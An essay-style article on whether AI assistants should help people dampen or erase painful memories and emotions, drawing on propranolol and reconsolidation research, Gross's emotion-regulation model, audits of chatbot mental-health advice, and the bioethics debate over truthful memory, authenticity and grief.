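# Should AI assistants help people remove painful emotions and memories?

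## What people ask for and what an assistant can do

People in pain have long asked friends, priests and doctors to help them feel less or remember less. Many now ask for the same help from AI assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude that are available at any hour. Whether an assistant should help depends partly on psychological evidence about which treatments work for whom, and partly on an older philosophical dispute about the worth of painful feelings and truthful memories. An aligned assistant reliably acts on what its user wants and what is good for her, within limits set by other people's interests. What a user wants is usually good for her, but it may not be when she asks to stop grieving.

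Three people ask an assistant to take away a painful emotion or memory. In case A, a woman whose husband died three weeks ago wants her grief to stop. She cries every day and sleeps badly, but she can still manage daily life. In case B, a woman who survived an assault has had nightmares about it for two years and wants the memory gone. In case C, a driver carelessly took his eyes off the road and killed a cyclist. Some months later, he wants to stop feeling guilty.

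Such a request can aim at four different things, and the driver's case shows them most clearly. He could ask to forget the collision. He could ask to remember it without the emotion, so that he would know he had killed a man but feel about it roughly as he feels about an accident in the newspaper. He could ask to change his interpretation from "I am a murderer" to "I did a careless thing that many drivers do, and this time a man died". Or he could ask to lift his general mood, with drink or an antidepressant, which would not target his thoughts or feelings about the cyclist in particular.

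People's wording rarely makes clear which of these they mean. The widow can hardly want to forget that her husband died, because then she would go looking for him. The survivor says she wants the memory gone, but if the nightmares stopped, she might no longer care about losing it.

### Memory, trauma and grief

Memory blunting, sometimes called memory dampening, weakens the emotion attached to a memory but leaves the facts. After blunting, the survivor in case B could still describe the assault to a court, without the terror. Memory erasure removes the memory of the event, so she could learn of the assault only from an outside source, such as a police file. Reappraisal changes an emotion by changing how a person interprets the event that caused it, as when the driver stops calling himself a murderer.

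Blunting a memory and erasing it are harder to separate in the brain than in theory. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, describes an experiment by Larry Cahill and colleagues. Volunteers were injected with either a placebo or propranolol, a beta-blocker (a drug that blocks the action of adrenaline). An hour later they watched slides that told either a dull story or a tragic one. The volunteers on propranolol found the tragic story very sad at the time. Two weeks later, the placebo group remembered the tragic story in much more detail than the dull one, as is normal, but the propranolol group did not. So the drug took away some of the detail along with the feeling.

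Propranolol acted there on consolidation, the process that makes a memory lasting in the hours after an event. Stress hormones strengthen this process through the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, which is why people remember a car crash for decades but forget the drive to work the day before. Those hours have long passed for the widow, the survivor and the driver, so a drug aimed at their memories would have to work on reconsolidation, in which a memory restabilises after recall and may be open to change. *Mapping memory at scale*, a review of fear memory research, gives the standard example, in which rats learned to fear a sound and propranolol given after they recalled the fear disrupted its reconsolidation.

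In people, the timing of a reminder seems to matter a good deal. *How Fear Memory is Updated* reports that reminding people of a learned fear ten minutes before extinction training (repeated exposure to the feared signal with no harm following) reduced the fear, with an effect that can last a year, while a reminder six hours before did not. The finding is uncertain, because *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* reports that only a minority of later studies have reproduced the benefit of the reminder.

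In post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a traumatic event leaves a person with persistent intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alarm. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, written for an audit of 41 language models. A soldier who came home some years ago still has nightmares, startles easily, avoids every reminder and feels numb, which strains his marriage. The survivor in case B may well have PTSD, though nightmares alone do not establish it.

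The audit also includes a case very similar to case A. A person whose spouse died three weeks ago cries, sleeps and eats poorly, and feels sadness in waves, but still copes from day to day. This is ordinary grief, which is painful but eases with time without treatment. Flathers and colleagues included it as a control, a case where the reasonable answer is no formal treatment.

Prolonged grief disorder is a diagnosis for intense, disabling grief that persists long after a death. According to Singer in *Naltrexone*, the American criteria require that at least 12 months have passed, that the mourner has yearned for the dead person or thought of little else nearly every day for the last month, and that the grief impairs ordinary life. The mourner must also have at least three other symptoms, such as disbelief, numbness, loneliness or avoidance of reminders. A man would probably meet these criteria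 if, fourteen months after his wife's death, he longs for her daily, cannot believe she is gone, will not enter her study, feels nothing for his friends and has stopped working. The World Health Organization's criteria require only six months, so a mourner at eight months could meet them but not the American ones, though the widow in case A cannot meet either set.

### Five points at which a feeling can change

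Much research on how people change their feelings uses a model by the psychologist James Gross. In *Emotion regulation*, Gross (2002) describes how a person enters a situation, attends to some aspect of it, gives that aspect a meaning, and then responds in feeling, behaviour and body. People can intervene at five points in this process, which Gross illustrates with a student facing an exam. An assistant can already do something at each of these points.

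The earliest strategy is situation selection, which means choosing which situations to enter. The student skips the last study session with her nervous classmates and has dinner with a friend who makes her laugh. An assistant can help the widow plan her first Sunday alone around a visit from her sister. Gross warns that relief now can lead to greater problems later, as when a shy person avoids company and ends up isolated. This warning applies to case B because avoidance is a symptom of PTSD, and an assistant that plans every journey to avoid the street where the assault happened may help keep the disorder going.

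Situation modification means changing a situation one is already in, as when the student tells her friend that she would rather talk about something else. An assistant can draft the widow's message asking colleagues not to mention the death. With access to her phone, it could also keep her husband's pictures out of the daily slideshow, silence an anniversary reminder, or make a copy of a holiday photograph without him in it. Altering a picture, unlike hiding it, changes evidence that she and other people may later rely on.

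The next strategy is attentional deployment, which means choosing what to pay attention to. The standard example is counting ceiling tiles when a conversation becomes upsetting, and a chat about football or gardening would also be a distraction. Gross includes rumination, or keeping attention fixed on the pain, in this category in his 1998 paper, which first set out the model in full. He cites findings that rumination makes depressive symptoms longer and more severe. A driver who goes over the collision with a chatbot every night may be ruminating, even if the replies are kind.

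Cognitive change alters the meaning a person gives to what she attends to. The student reminds herself that it is only a test and no measure of her worth. Reappraisal is a form of cognitive change, and a system that works in words can help more here than at any other point in the model. But the model doesn't require the new meaning to be true, and Gross lists denial under cognitive change alongside reappraisal. In one early study, the psychologist Richard Lazarus showed students a film of a circumcision ritual. Some heard a soundtrack that denied the pain and dwelt on the joy of the occasion. They reported a better mood and showed lower skin conductance (a measure of arousal) than students who watched in silence. Later researchers did not always replicate the result, but it suggests that denial can also bring relief. An assistant might make the driver feel better by telling him that the cyclist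 came out of nowhere, which is false, or that carelessness is different from malice, which is true.

Response modulation acts on an emotion already under way, as when the student fails the exam and hides her embarrassment. Relaxation exercises, alcohol and many medicines also act at this stage. An assistant can talk someone through an exercise, explain what a medicine does and suggest what to ask a doctor. Hiding a feeling does little to reduce it. Gross showed volunteers a short film of an amputation. Those told to hide their reactions looked less disgusted than people who simply watched, but they felt just as disgusted and showed more bodily arousal. Others were told to think about the film in a way that would leave them feeling nothing, and they felt less disgust with no extra arousal. So telling the widow to hide her feelings would probably do little to relieve them.

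Memory blunting fits Gross's model awkwardly. Gross places beta-blockers under response modulation because they calm a racing heart. But in Cahill's experiment, a beta-blocker changed what participants remembered two weeks later without changing how sad they felt at the time. The model describes a single emotional episode, whereas blunting would change every later episode that the memory sets off. Erasure is easier to place. Gross counts internal situations, such as imagined ones, as well as external ones. If a recollection is an internal situation, then erasure is an extreme form of situation selection, because the person never enters that situation again.

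### What assistants do with this

In the later version of the model, which McRae and Gross describe in *Emotion Regulation*, a person first identifies a need for regulation, then selects a strategy, carries it out and monitors whether it is working. *ER-EDF* (2026), a framework for spoken AI replies, applies the first three steps to a machine's response to someone else's distress, so the system has to decide whether the feeling needs changing before it tries to change it.

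Designers of AI companions have begun to build answers to this question into their tests. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional companionship, gives its lowest mark to replies that tell users to cheer up regardless of their state, and to replies that fail to help when a user explicitly asks for help with a feeling. On its face, the second rule covers the widow and penalizes an assistant that declines her request. But the benchmark also separates regulation from "holding", which roughly means staying with a feeling without trying to change it. The choice between them depends on what the user needs, which is the point in dispute in the widow's case.

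Guided exercises are further along. *Breaking Negative Cycles* (2026) describes a system that uses prompts for each of Gross's five points to help users reflect on an episode and plan for the next one. In *Feasibility, acceptability and potential effects of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy*, Berglund, Eklund and colleagues (2026) evaluated eight weekly online modules for people with probable prolonged grief disorder. Participants visited the grave or the hospital, wrote about the moment of death in detail, wrote letters to the dead person, tested their bleakest beliefs about themselves and planned meaningful activities. An assistant could present all of these tasks. But psychologists in the study also assessed every participant beforehand, checked for suicide risk each week and telephoned anyone who got worse, and an ordinary chatbot does none of this.

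The audit by Flathers and colleagues shows what current models recommend for people in situations close to cases A and B. Asked an open question about what they would recommend, the models named an average of 5 treatments or resources for the bereaved spouse, compared with nearly 12 across all the cases. They suggested supportive psychotherapy in 54% of their answers to that question and another about therapy. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated supportive psychotherapy +2.8 as an initial choice and no therapy +1.8. So the models lean towards some treatment even where the audit's designers thought none was necessary.

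Answers depended heavily on how the question was phrased. Calm, a meditation app, appeared in 1.1% of answers to the open question and 84% of answers when the user asked about apps. For the soldier with PTSD, 92% of answers to the open and therapy questions included EMDR, a therapy in which patients recall the trauma while their eyes follow a moving target. The researchers sent single messages outside any conversation, and none of their users asked to stop a feeling or erase a memory. The figures describe advice about treatment, and a plea like the widow's might get a quite different answer.

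Present AI assistants can supply words, pictures, plans and information, but they cannot edit a brain directly. Any change in the person comes through what she reads, sees and does, or through a doctor she later consults.

### From pills to chatbots

The modern debate began with drugs. In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics took up the early propranolol research, quoted Macbeth's plea to a doctor to "pluck from the memory a rooted sorrow", and warned that such drugs could separate people's feelings from the truth of what had happened to them. Critics replied that the choice belongs to the sufferer. Work on reconsolidation then moved attention from preventing traumatic memories to weakening old ones, with mixed results in patients. Once prolonged grief became a diagnosis, the debate extended to bereavement. Singer sets out both sides of the argument over a trial of naltrexone, a drug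 that blocks the rewarding effects of opioids, as a way to reduce yearning for the dead. Opponents feared the pill would make mourners forget the dead and drift from the living, while supporters hoped that less yearning would let other people matter to them again. Meanwhile, people had started talking to chatbots. *Non-death loss and GenAI* describes general-purpose chatbots as fast becoming some of the world's largest providers of mental health support in practice. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions in which users said they liked that a chatbot is always available, does not judge, and spares them from burdening a friend. Some of this use already resembles the driver's request. *Remember You* (2026) reports on a mourner who had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She worked through the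 guilt with a griefbot, a chatbot that imitates a particular dead person, and felt better even though she knew it was not real.

### The exact and safe edit

Much of the philosophy concerns a procedure that nobody can yet perform, which removes exactly the memory or feeling a person names, without risk or side effects. Philosophers need this hypothetical because people can always object that a real drug is unsafe or does not work. That objection may settle what to do today, but it leaves open whether removing the memory or feeling would be right if the drug were safe and effective.

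Suppose the driver could have an edit tonight that removed his guilt but left his knowledge intact. If that would still be wrong, the problem is the loss of guilt, which also counts to some degree against a conversation that removes it more slowly. Otherwise, the assistant's remaining reasons to hold back are practical, and better methods could remove them.

Even an "exact" edit requires a choice about what to remove. The assault has affected two years of the survivor's life. She has nightmares, she may have moved, and her friends now speak to her carefully. Removing only her memory of that night would leave her with all of these and no explanation for them, while removing them too would take away much more than she asked for.

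## The view that painful memories should stay truthful

Most people can see the objection to removing only the night of the assault, since the survivor in case B would be left with a life she could no longer explain. In 2003, the President's Council on Bioethics had serious doubts even about blunting, which would let her keep every fact about the assault and take away only the terror.

The Council takes this view because it thinks a memory can mislead through its emotion even when its facts are accurate. Remembering well, it says, means remembering "at the right pitch". If we feel too much, the past consumes us, and if we feel too little, we recall joyful, horrible and trivial things in the same flat tone. Blunting a memory changes how we feel about what happened while leaving the facts in place, so a terrible act may come to seem less terrible than it was.

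### The murder witness

The Council imagines a man who sees a shocking murder. He fears the images will haunt him, so he immediately takes propranolol, and his brain stores the murder as it would any neutral event. When people ask him about it later, he says, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible." The Council thinks he is, in a sense, no longer a genuine witness.

This argument has two steps. The drug weakens the feeling that comes with the memory, and the weaker feeling then changes the witness's opinion of the murder, because people judge how bad an event was partly by how they feel when they recall it. The first step is what blunting means. The second is a psychological claim for which the Council cites no study. It is plausible, since someone who can recall a quarrel without annoyance may conclude that the quarrel was minor. But feeling can also weaken without changing judgement.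 A homicide detective may describe her hundredth murder calmly and still think murder is as bad as she ever did. The witness could do the same, particularly if he remembers that he was horrified at the time and knows that he took a drug afterwards. However, he has only one murder to judge from and no colleagues to correct him, so his opinion may change more easily than hers.

Untreated trauma also distorts judgement. Two years after an assault, a survivor may wake at night behind a locked door, convinced that she is in danger. The Council concedes that traumatic memories can "grossly distort and disfigure" a person's psyche, and that drugs may restore "a normal and fitting emotional life" to some sufferers. If a memory is truthful when its emotional intensity fits the event, then weakening one that is far too intense makes it more truthful.

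How much more truthful her view of the world becomes depends on which feeling the treatment removes. Horror is a fitting response to what her attacker did, meaning that it matches the act in kind and strength, and it still fits after two years. Terror fits a present danger, and there is none in her bedroom. A treatment that removed only the terror would correct her view of the world, but one that also removed the horror would introduce a new mistake.

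Someone also has to decide how painful a memory should be. In reply to the Council's warning that drugs could ease the shame of shameful acts, Henry, Fishman and Youngner (2007), in *Propranolol and the Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, ask who decides which acts are shameful. They imagine a teenager who is ashamed of homosexual fantasies. May a liberal psychiatrist prescribe propranolol for that shame, and may a fundamentalist one? A defender of the Council can answer that the teenager has nothing to be ashamed of, so relieving the shame wouldn't falsify anything. That seems right, but it relies on a moral view that some psychiatrists reject. We can know that murder is terrible without settling such disputes, but people disagree about how painful the memory of an affair or a killing in war should be.

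### Deciding too early

The Council also points out that the witness has to take the drug within hours, before anyone can tell whether he will develop PTSD or recover unaided, or know what the murder will come to mean to him. People sometimes "redeem" a painful memory, in the Council's word, by working it into the story of their lives, and a drug taken on the first night might prevent that. The Council quotes the psychologist Daniel Schacter, who argues that people need to confront intrusive memories, and that blunting them could bring short-term relief but make symptoms last longer. Schacter also allows that a beta-blocker could make the memory easier to face.

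*Disembodied neurorights* (Guevara and Muñoz, 2026) quotes a version of this view by Przemysław Zawadzki and Agnieszka Adamczyk. They worry that a person who removes or dampens a bad memory may miss a "redemption sequence", a part of a life story in which suffering leads to something good, such as a decision to help others.

Henry and colleagues reply that in PTSD the memories are often too powerful for patients to work through. Youngner recalls psychoanalysts in the early 1970s who opposed antidepressants for severely depressed patients. They granted that the drugs might remove unbearable symptoms, but thought that patients would then never deal with their underlying problems. Clinicians later found that psychotherapy was almost impossible with severely depressed patients, and that the drugs often freed people to do it. Henry and colleagues leave it to research to show whether trauma is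 similar to depression in this way, but the analogy undermines the assumption that people need to feel the full force of the pain to recover.

The argument from time also weakens as the memory gets older. After two years, the survivor knows that she has not recovered on her own. In *Emotion and memory can't be safely separated*, Wilkinson describes a woman who still felt as if a monster were clawing out her heart more than a year after discovering her husband's infidelity. She had three sessions of a therapy in which patients take propranolol an hour before deliberately recalling the event. The pain faded into the background and she got on with her life. Wilkinson, a doctor who cares for newborns and sometimes for bereaved parents, still wants limits on such treatment, but this woman already knew what the betrayal meant to her when she began it.

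The Council's point about time applies more to the widow in case A than to the survivor or the driver. Three weeks after the death, she cannot know what place it will have in her life, and her grief will probably ease without any intervention.

### Loving feebly

The Council ends its discussion of memory by imagining people who have only happy memories. Loss would not hurt them, but the Council suspects this is because they "loved feebly" and did not much value what they had. Injustice would not make them shudder, perhaps because they cared little about justice.

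This is a persuasive picture of a shallow life, but a weaker reason to refuse a particular request, because hardly anyone asks to remove everything painful from their past. The survivor wants to be rid of the memory of one night. A lack of pain is also a sign of weak love only when nothing else explains it. If a widow is calm because of a drug, her calm does not show that she loved her husband less, just as a patient's stillness under anaesthetic does not show courage.

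If people could treat the pain of any loss by the next morning, they might gradually become less attached to the things they could lose. They could also become more attached, since some people keep their distance from others because they dread losing them. The Council has no evidence on this and admits that its answers to such questions are speculative.

### A weak drug and an unreliable memory

Henry and colleagues reply that the Council exaggerates, and much of their argument rests on experience with propranolol itself. Tens of millions of people have taken the drug for high blood pressure and heart conditions, often for years and at higher doses than anyone would take after a trauma. No severe memory problems have emerged among them, and there is no sign that the drug let them escape bad feelings about the past.

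Henry and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this evidence. Several experiments found that propranolol weakened memory for facts as well as emotion, and nobody had systematically studied memory loss in people who take the drug for blood pressure. Doctors know only what patients happen to mention. Henry and colleagues cite zolpidem, a sleeping pill whose users sometimes drove their cars and remembered nothing about it. Doctors recognised how common such effects were only after the drug was on the market. Heart patients are also not a very close comparison, because few of them took a pill in the hours after a disaster, and they would be unlikely to tell a cardiologist that their memory of a funeral had become slightly less emotional.

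The defense that propranolol is too weak to distort a memory also raises the possibility that it is too weak to help anyone, which is a question for the clinical trials. The Council described existing beta-blockers as weak precursors of drugs to come, so its objection was always partly to stronger drugs.

A more general reply is that our memories change anyway. The Council writes that memory "selectively retains and deletes, reconfigures and reintegrates" what we have lived through. It argues that perfect recall would be a curse, and cites Shereshevskii, a memory patient whose photographic memory prevented him from forming normal relationships. *Why Remember?*, an essay in the religious magazine First Things, raises the question of why we should not help people shed the memories that cripple them, if memory has to sort our experience anyway.

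Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, argues that forgetting with a drug would differ from ordinary forgetting because people could control it. We ordinarily forget without choosing to. A man can put away photographs after a break-up, but this only removes reminders and doesn't change the memory itself. Immanuel Kant wrote himself a note that he must entirely forget the name Lampe, but such a note would remind him of it. A reliable drug would let people forget on purpose, and they would often choose to forget what embarrasses them.

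Control over memory makes self-serving edits easier, but unaided memory can be untruthful too. Leuenberger points out that people probably distort their memories to keep their life stories coherent. A driver who never takes a drug to change his memory may, over ten years, come to remember the cyclist as further out in the road than he was. If truthfulness is what matters, this gradual distortion is as bad as a deliberate edit with the same result.

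### Two kinds of identity

The Council also warns that rewriting memories could undermine "our true identity". The philosopher David DeGrazia objected that this could mean either numerical identity, which is being the same individual over time, or narrative identity, which is the story by which a person understands who they are.

Memory editing does not threaten numerical identity. Suppose Lady Macbeth, who helped murder King Duncan, takes a drug and forgets the murder. If this changed her numerical identity, she would no longer exist, and the woman in her place would be innocent. But people forget important facts about their lives without ceasing to exist, and the Council itself says that Lady Macbeth, cured of her torment, "would remain the murderess she was".

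But erasing the memory would change her narrative identity, because the story she tells about herself would no longer include the murder, which explains much of what she did next. If she only blunted the memory, the murder would stay in the story but no longer trouble her.

Still, a change of story is not bad in itself. A corrupt official who reforms changes his narrative identity a great deal, and we admire him for it. The survivor may one day stop thinking of herself mainly as a victim, which would also be a large and probably welcome change. So the objection from identity needs a further reason why the new story is worse than the old one, and the obvious one is that the new story is false.

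Recent proposals for "neurorights", rights that protect a person's brain and mind, use identity in yet another sense. Guevara and Muñoz cite a definition of personal identity as experiencing oneself as the same person over time. Someone can lose that experience while remaining numerically the same person, with the facts of their life story unchanged. Leuenberger describes a patient, R.B., whose memories stopped feeling like his own after an accident. He could picture himself studying with friends in his residence hall and knew it had happened to him, but it felt like imagining a scene someone else had described. When he had to learn to walk again, he felt no sense of loss, because he didn't feel that he was the one who used to walk. A drug that blunted memories in this way would bring relief, but the relief would be rather disturbing.

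### Being true to oneself

Authenticity means being true to oneself, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. DeGrazia holds that people create themselves through the values and projects they adopt, and that this self-creation is authentic if it is autonomous and honest. On a view derived from Harry Frankfurt, a choice is authentic if the person wholeheartedly endorses the desire behind it, and honesty is not a separate requirement. Alexandre Erler thinks both views leave out that people have characteristic ways of responding to what happens to them, and that they sometimes have good reason to stay true to these.

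The three views differ on Lady Macbeth. If she erases her memory of the murder and has no second thoughts about doing so, nothing about this is inauthentic on the Frankfurt view. It is inauthentic on DeGrazia's view, because she now falsely believes that she had no part in Duncan's death, and Erler agrees. If she only blunts the memory, she still knows what she did, so she seems to meet DeGrazia's requirement of honesty. Erler still objects, because she would otherwise have felt guilty, guilt was the right response, and she disabled her own capacity to feel it.

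A defender of DeGrazia might say that the blunted Lady Macbeth does deceive herself about how wrong the murder was. But that assumes there is a moral truth about the murder, which many who believe in self-creation would deny.

Erler uses the case of an assassin who never felt any guilt to distinguish authenticity from fitting emotion. We would call the assassin callous but not inauthentic, since he has suppressed nothing. The Council conflates the complaint that a person's feelings no longer match what happened with the complaint that she has interfered with the self that would have had fitting feelings.

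In Erler's hardest case, as *Memory-Modulation* retells it, classmates bullied two friends, Elisabeth and Sonya, in high school. Years later, the same classmates invite them to parties. Sonya goes happily. Elisabeth wants an apology first, but she also wishes she could be more like Sonya, so she takes propranolol. Afterwards she remembers the bullying without pain or resentment, and she treats the classmates as if she had forgiven them, although they never apologized.

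Elisabeth has no false beliefs, and she chose freely. Sonya's easy forgiveness is as reasonable as Elisabeth's refusal to forgive. Erler still thinks Elisabeth has given up something of her own that deserved respect, but he leaves open whether the gain in her well-being could justify the loss.

This is the weakest part of the case against blunting. Elisabeth regrets her unforgiving temper, and it is hard to see why she has much reason to keep it just because it is hers. Leuenberger objects that such accounts would encourage a thoroughly bad person to stay bad. Erler avoids that result by asking people to stay true to themselves only where doing so would be praiseworthy, but then the reason to keep a trait comes mostly from its being praiseworthy. *Erasing traumatic memories* raises a different objection, that authenticity seems to require a firm core self, which experimental results in cognitive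 science increasingly call into question. Erler's account can survive some of this objection because it needs only the dispositions Elisabeth actually has, and these could be real even without a core self beneath them.

Erler also doesn't think that authenticity always outweighs other concerns. He discusses Carl, who has painful memories of childhood abuse and later shot a man dead. If neither therapy nor propranolol could relieve Carl's suffering enough, Erler thinks it might be permissible for him to erase his memories of the abuse. Carl would have a reason to try therapy first, even if it was harder, and his doctors should encourage him to, but the choice should probably be his. Erler is much less willing to let him forget the killing, partly because of what Carl owes the dead man.

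### Keeping the story straight

Leuenberger tries to specify more precisely which edits do damage. On her account, an authentic person lives by a story about herself that is accurate, coherent and reasonably clear about who she is. A woman who considers herself helpful but always refuses to help has to keep explaining her behaviour away. A man who believes that only bad luck has stopped him from writing a masterpiece has left it unclear whether he is a writer.

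By this test, the most dangerous edits are those that remove or falsify facts. Suppose Elisabeth had founded a campaign against bullying and then erased her memories of school. She would still care about the campaign, but without knowing one of her main reasons. Other people would know things about her past that she did not, and she could not correct them if they got it wrong. The longer she waited before erasing the memories, the worse these problems would be, because more of her life would depend on the missing years. It would help if the change were gradual, or if she at least remembered having the treatment.

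Some facts matter more than others. A man who remembers every conversation he had with his father may understand himself less well than one who has forgotten most of them but sees the pattern. What people do also tends to define them more than what others do to them. So forgetting the assault could damage the survivor's story less than forgetting the collision would damage the driver's, although her loss could still be serious.

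Blunting is mostly compatible with this view. Leuenberger thinks that if Elisabeth knows what her classmates did and how she felt about it, she can lose the vivid images and the revived anger without much harm to authenticity. Blunting may even help a person be more authentic. For example, a woman who sees herself as helpful, but is too exhausted by PTSD to help anyone, could become the person she thinks she is. Blunting could also make it easier for someone who cannot bear to think about an event to fit it into her life story.

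The murder witness would pass Leuenberger's test too, provided he remembers that the murder horrified him. The Council would presumably reply that knowing he was horrified is no substitute for still being horrified. That knowledge is probably enough to give an accurate account of the murder, but one may need the feeling itself to stay angry enough to do something about such crimes. Erler makes a similar point about Elisabeth, who might never join a campaign against bullying once her resentment has gone.

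In *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, Zawadzki (2023) proposes that the discussion focus on identity and autonomy instead of authenticity. Other people help shape a person's life story. The philosopher Marya Schechtman requires the story to fit the basic facts, and other people's accounts serve as the check. A man who sincerely believes he is Lenin is still not Lenin. Hilde Lindemann objects that other people can be as biased as oneself. For Françoise Baylis, a stable identity is a balance between how a person sees herself and how others see her, and it matters morally whether she reached that balance freely or under oppression. Zawadzki finds Baylis's idea the most useful for judging memory editing.

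Zawadzki's approach considers whether someone is changing her memory to suit other people, which the other accounts can miss. Suppose the survivor wants to blunt her memory because the nightmares exhaust her, or because her family is tired of hearing about the assault. The edit could be the same in both cases, and her beliefs equally accurate afterwards, but only in the second would she be doing it to suit her family. But if a balance with others were all that mattered, there would be no problem with a family agreeing on a comfortable falsehood, so the approach still seems to need something like Schechtman's requirement that the story fit the facts.

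### How far the two sides differ

The bioethicist Erik Parens argues that the Council and its critics disagree less than their language suggests. Both think it is generally good to weaken a traumatic memory when its intensity is out of proportion to the event, as in PTSD, and generally bad to weaken proportionate feelings about ordinary human difficulties. In cases between these, reasonable people can look at the same facts and reach different conclusions.

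The texts mostly support his view. The Council finds "great force" in the case for relieving memories that ruin a life, especially a child's. Hurley (2010) argues that beta-blockers carry moral risks for soldiers who have committed violence, but also that PTSD itself has no moral value and that doctors should keep looking for ways to treat and prevent it. Henry and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, share the Council's fear that people will come to treat normal unhappiness as a medical problem. They imagine a drug company that repackages propranolol under a new name and advertises it to people who have had a humiliating day at the office.

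In *Enduring Questions and the Ethics of Memory Blunting*, Vukov (2017) finds both camps' positions problematic and defends an alternative meant to keep what motivates each. He also doubts that neuroscience has overturned traditional morality on this issue. In his view, memory-blunting drugs give people a new occasion to think about old questions of what it means to be human.

Parens's talk of proportion leaves open what a feeling should be in proportion to, and a feeling can be in proportion to one thing and out of proportion to another. The survivor's terror was proportionate on the night of the assault, but two years later it is out of proportion to any danger she faces and is wrecking her sleep. She seems to fall within the first area of agreement. The widow's grief is proportionate by almost any measure, which puts her in the second. The driver is between them. He did something seriously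 wrong, so some guilt is proportionate, but "I am a murderer" overstates what he did.

### Blunting, erasure and reappraisal

The demand for truthful memory applies most directly to erasure, which removes facts from memory. But erasure does not always create a false belief. If the survivor erased her memory of the assault and kept a note saying so, she would know less about her life without being wrong about it. If she also erased her memory of deciding to do this, she would probably fill the gap with something untrue, such as that she had spent a quiet evening at home.

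Whether the objection applies to blunting depends on how strong the feeling is before and after. Blunting makes a memory more truthful if it reduces an overwhelming feeling to a level that fits the event, but less truthful if it removes a feeling that already fit. A drug is unlikely to stop at exactly the right point, and the person who takes it may struggle to notice that it has gone too far, because she would be judging with the feelings it has weakened.

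The objection does not apply to reappraisal when the new interpretation is truer than the old one. Many people who survive an assault blame themselves for having walked home alone. A woman who comes to see that her attacker was responsible feels better and understands the event more accurately. The same is true of a driver who killed someone by accident and stops calling himself a murderer.

Comforting falsehoods are also objectionable on this view. If the driver comes to believe falsely that the cyclist swerved in front of him, he is in one respect worse off than if he had blunted the memory, because blunting would have left him with the right facts. Erler suggests that Elisabeth, instead of taking a drug, could learn to see herself as a survivor who overcame great hardship. This reappraisal is acceptable as long as she did overcome it.

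Many consolations are not clearly true or false. "He didn't suffer" may comfort the widow, but perhaps nobody knows whether he did. "It was a moment's carelessness" is fair to the driver if he glanced away for a second, but misleading if he had been reading messages for the last half mile. A useful test is whether he could still believe it after reading the full police report. If not, it should be treated as a falsehood.

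Repeating a true statement can dull a painful emotion much as a drug would. Erler imagines Elisabeth dulling her memories by repeating positive mantras every day, which wear the feeling down directly without giving her any reason to change her mind. He thinks his objection to propranolol would apply just as much to the mantras. A chatbot that truthfully told the driver every night that he never meant to kill anyone could wear away his guilt in the same way.

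## The view that grief is worth having

A grieving widow could feel better without forgetting her husband or believing anything false about him. In *Head Case*, a New Yorker essay on psychiatry, Menand (2010) imagines a pill that would do this. It relieves the physical pain of bereavement, such as sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite, but doesn't weaken love for the dead person or memory of them. Menand supposes that grief lifts by itself after six months, and asks whether you would take the pill today to feel as you will then anyway. He guesses that most people would say no.

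His description fits two pills. One lets the widow sleep and stops her crying. The other immediately gives her the state of mind she would otherwise have reached in six months, with less longing and probably less anger and guilt. Someone might gladly take the first pill but hesitate to take the second.

One possible reason to refuse is what the psychiatrist Gerald Klerman called "pharmacological Calvinism", the belief that happiness is worth nothing unless you have worked for it. Menand points out that we don't think less of people who were born fearless and never had to master their fear. We also interfere with our feelings all the time, for example by taking hot baths or pinching ourselves to stop laughing (Kahane 2011, *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*). Menand also suggests, more promisingly, that grief may do something for us, or that we may not want to be people who feel no deep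 sorrow when someone we love dies.

### Aspirin for grief

The philosopher Sean Greenberg (2010), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, said he would take Menand's pill without hesitation. He thinks that the thought is what matters in an emotion, and that the feeling only happens to accompany it in human beings. The pill does not change the widow's thoughts about her husband, so if she would take aspirin for a headache, she should take the pill for her grief.

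Greenberg supports the claim about thoughts with an example. When we tell a friend about an injustice done to us, we want her to be angry, but an angry feeling that just happened to come over her would not satisfy us, because we want her to see the injustice. This shows that the feeling is not enough without the thought, but not that the thought is enough on its own. Most of us would also be disappointed by a friend who agreed that it was unjust but felt no anger.

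Jennifer Church replies that we could value painful feelings even if they merely accompanied our thoughts, because they keep us thinking longer about what is important. She also thinks emotions help us hold on to impulses that we cannot act on at once. On her view, grief sustains longing, and a person who stopped feeling grief would lose a link between thought and action. If she is right, there is reason to doubt that any pill could remove the pain without changing the love.

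In the Odyssey, Helen puts a similar drug in her guests' wine, and for a day nobody who drinks it will weep, even if he sees his brother killed. In Practical Ethics' *Good Grief?*, Roger Crisp imagines a permanent version that removes only the unpleasant feeling. After taking it, Odysseus's son Telemachus would still think fondly of his missing father and want to search for him. The only drawback Crisp identifies is that Telemachus could no longer enjoy a good cry over a story. When a reader objects that grief is a response to reality, Crisp answers that the only aspect of reality missed would be "the appropriateness of grieving", and he doubts that this property exists.

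If that doubt is right and no emotion is more appropriate than another, then the assault survivor's terror in case B is not inappropriate either, and we lose one reason for treating it, though it still hurts. But a defender of the pill doesn't need to go so far. Schönherr observes that people with painful emotions nearly always have reasons of the "wrong kind" not to feel them, meaning reasons that don't bear on whether the emotion fits. One such reason is that grief hurts. Even if the widow's grief fits her loss perfectly, she can still have good reason to want less of it. Her opponents therefore have to explain what she would lose by grieving less.

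### Losing sight of the loss

Moller's *Love and Death* (2007) starts from research in which many widowed people returned to their usual level of well-being within a few months. He doesn't conclude that they had never loved their spouses, since people who would have risked their lives for a husband or wife also recover, and academics who are denied tenure soon get over it even though they clearly wanted it. He thinks quick recovery is regrettable because of what it implies about how important the dead person was and how well the survivor understands her loss.

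His argument about understanding begins with the claim that emotions are part of how we perceive value. A woman who knows that her husband is dead but feels nothing has not fully taken it in. After a few months, most survivors feel far less than the loss warrants, so they no longer perceive how much they have lost. Being deluded about one's own condition is bad even when it is comfortable, so they have something to regret.

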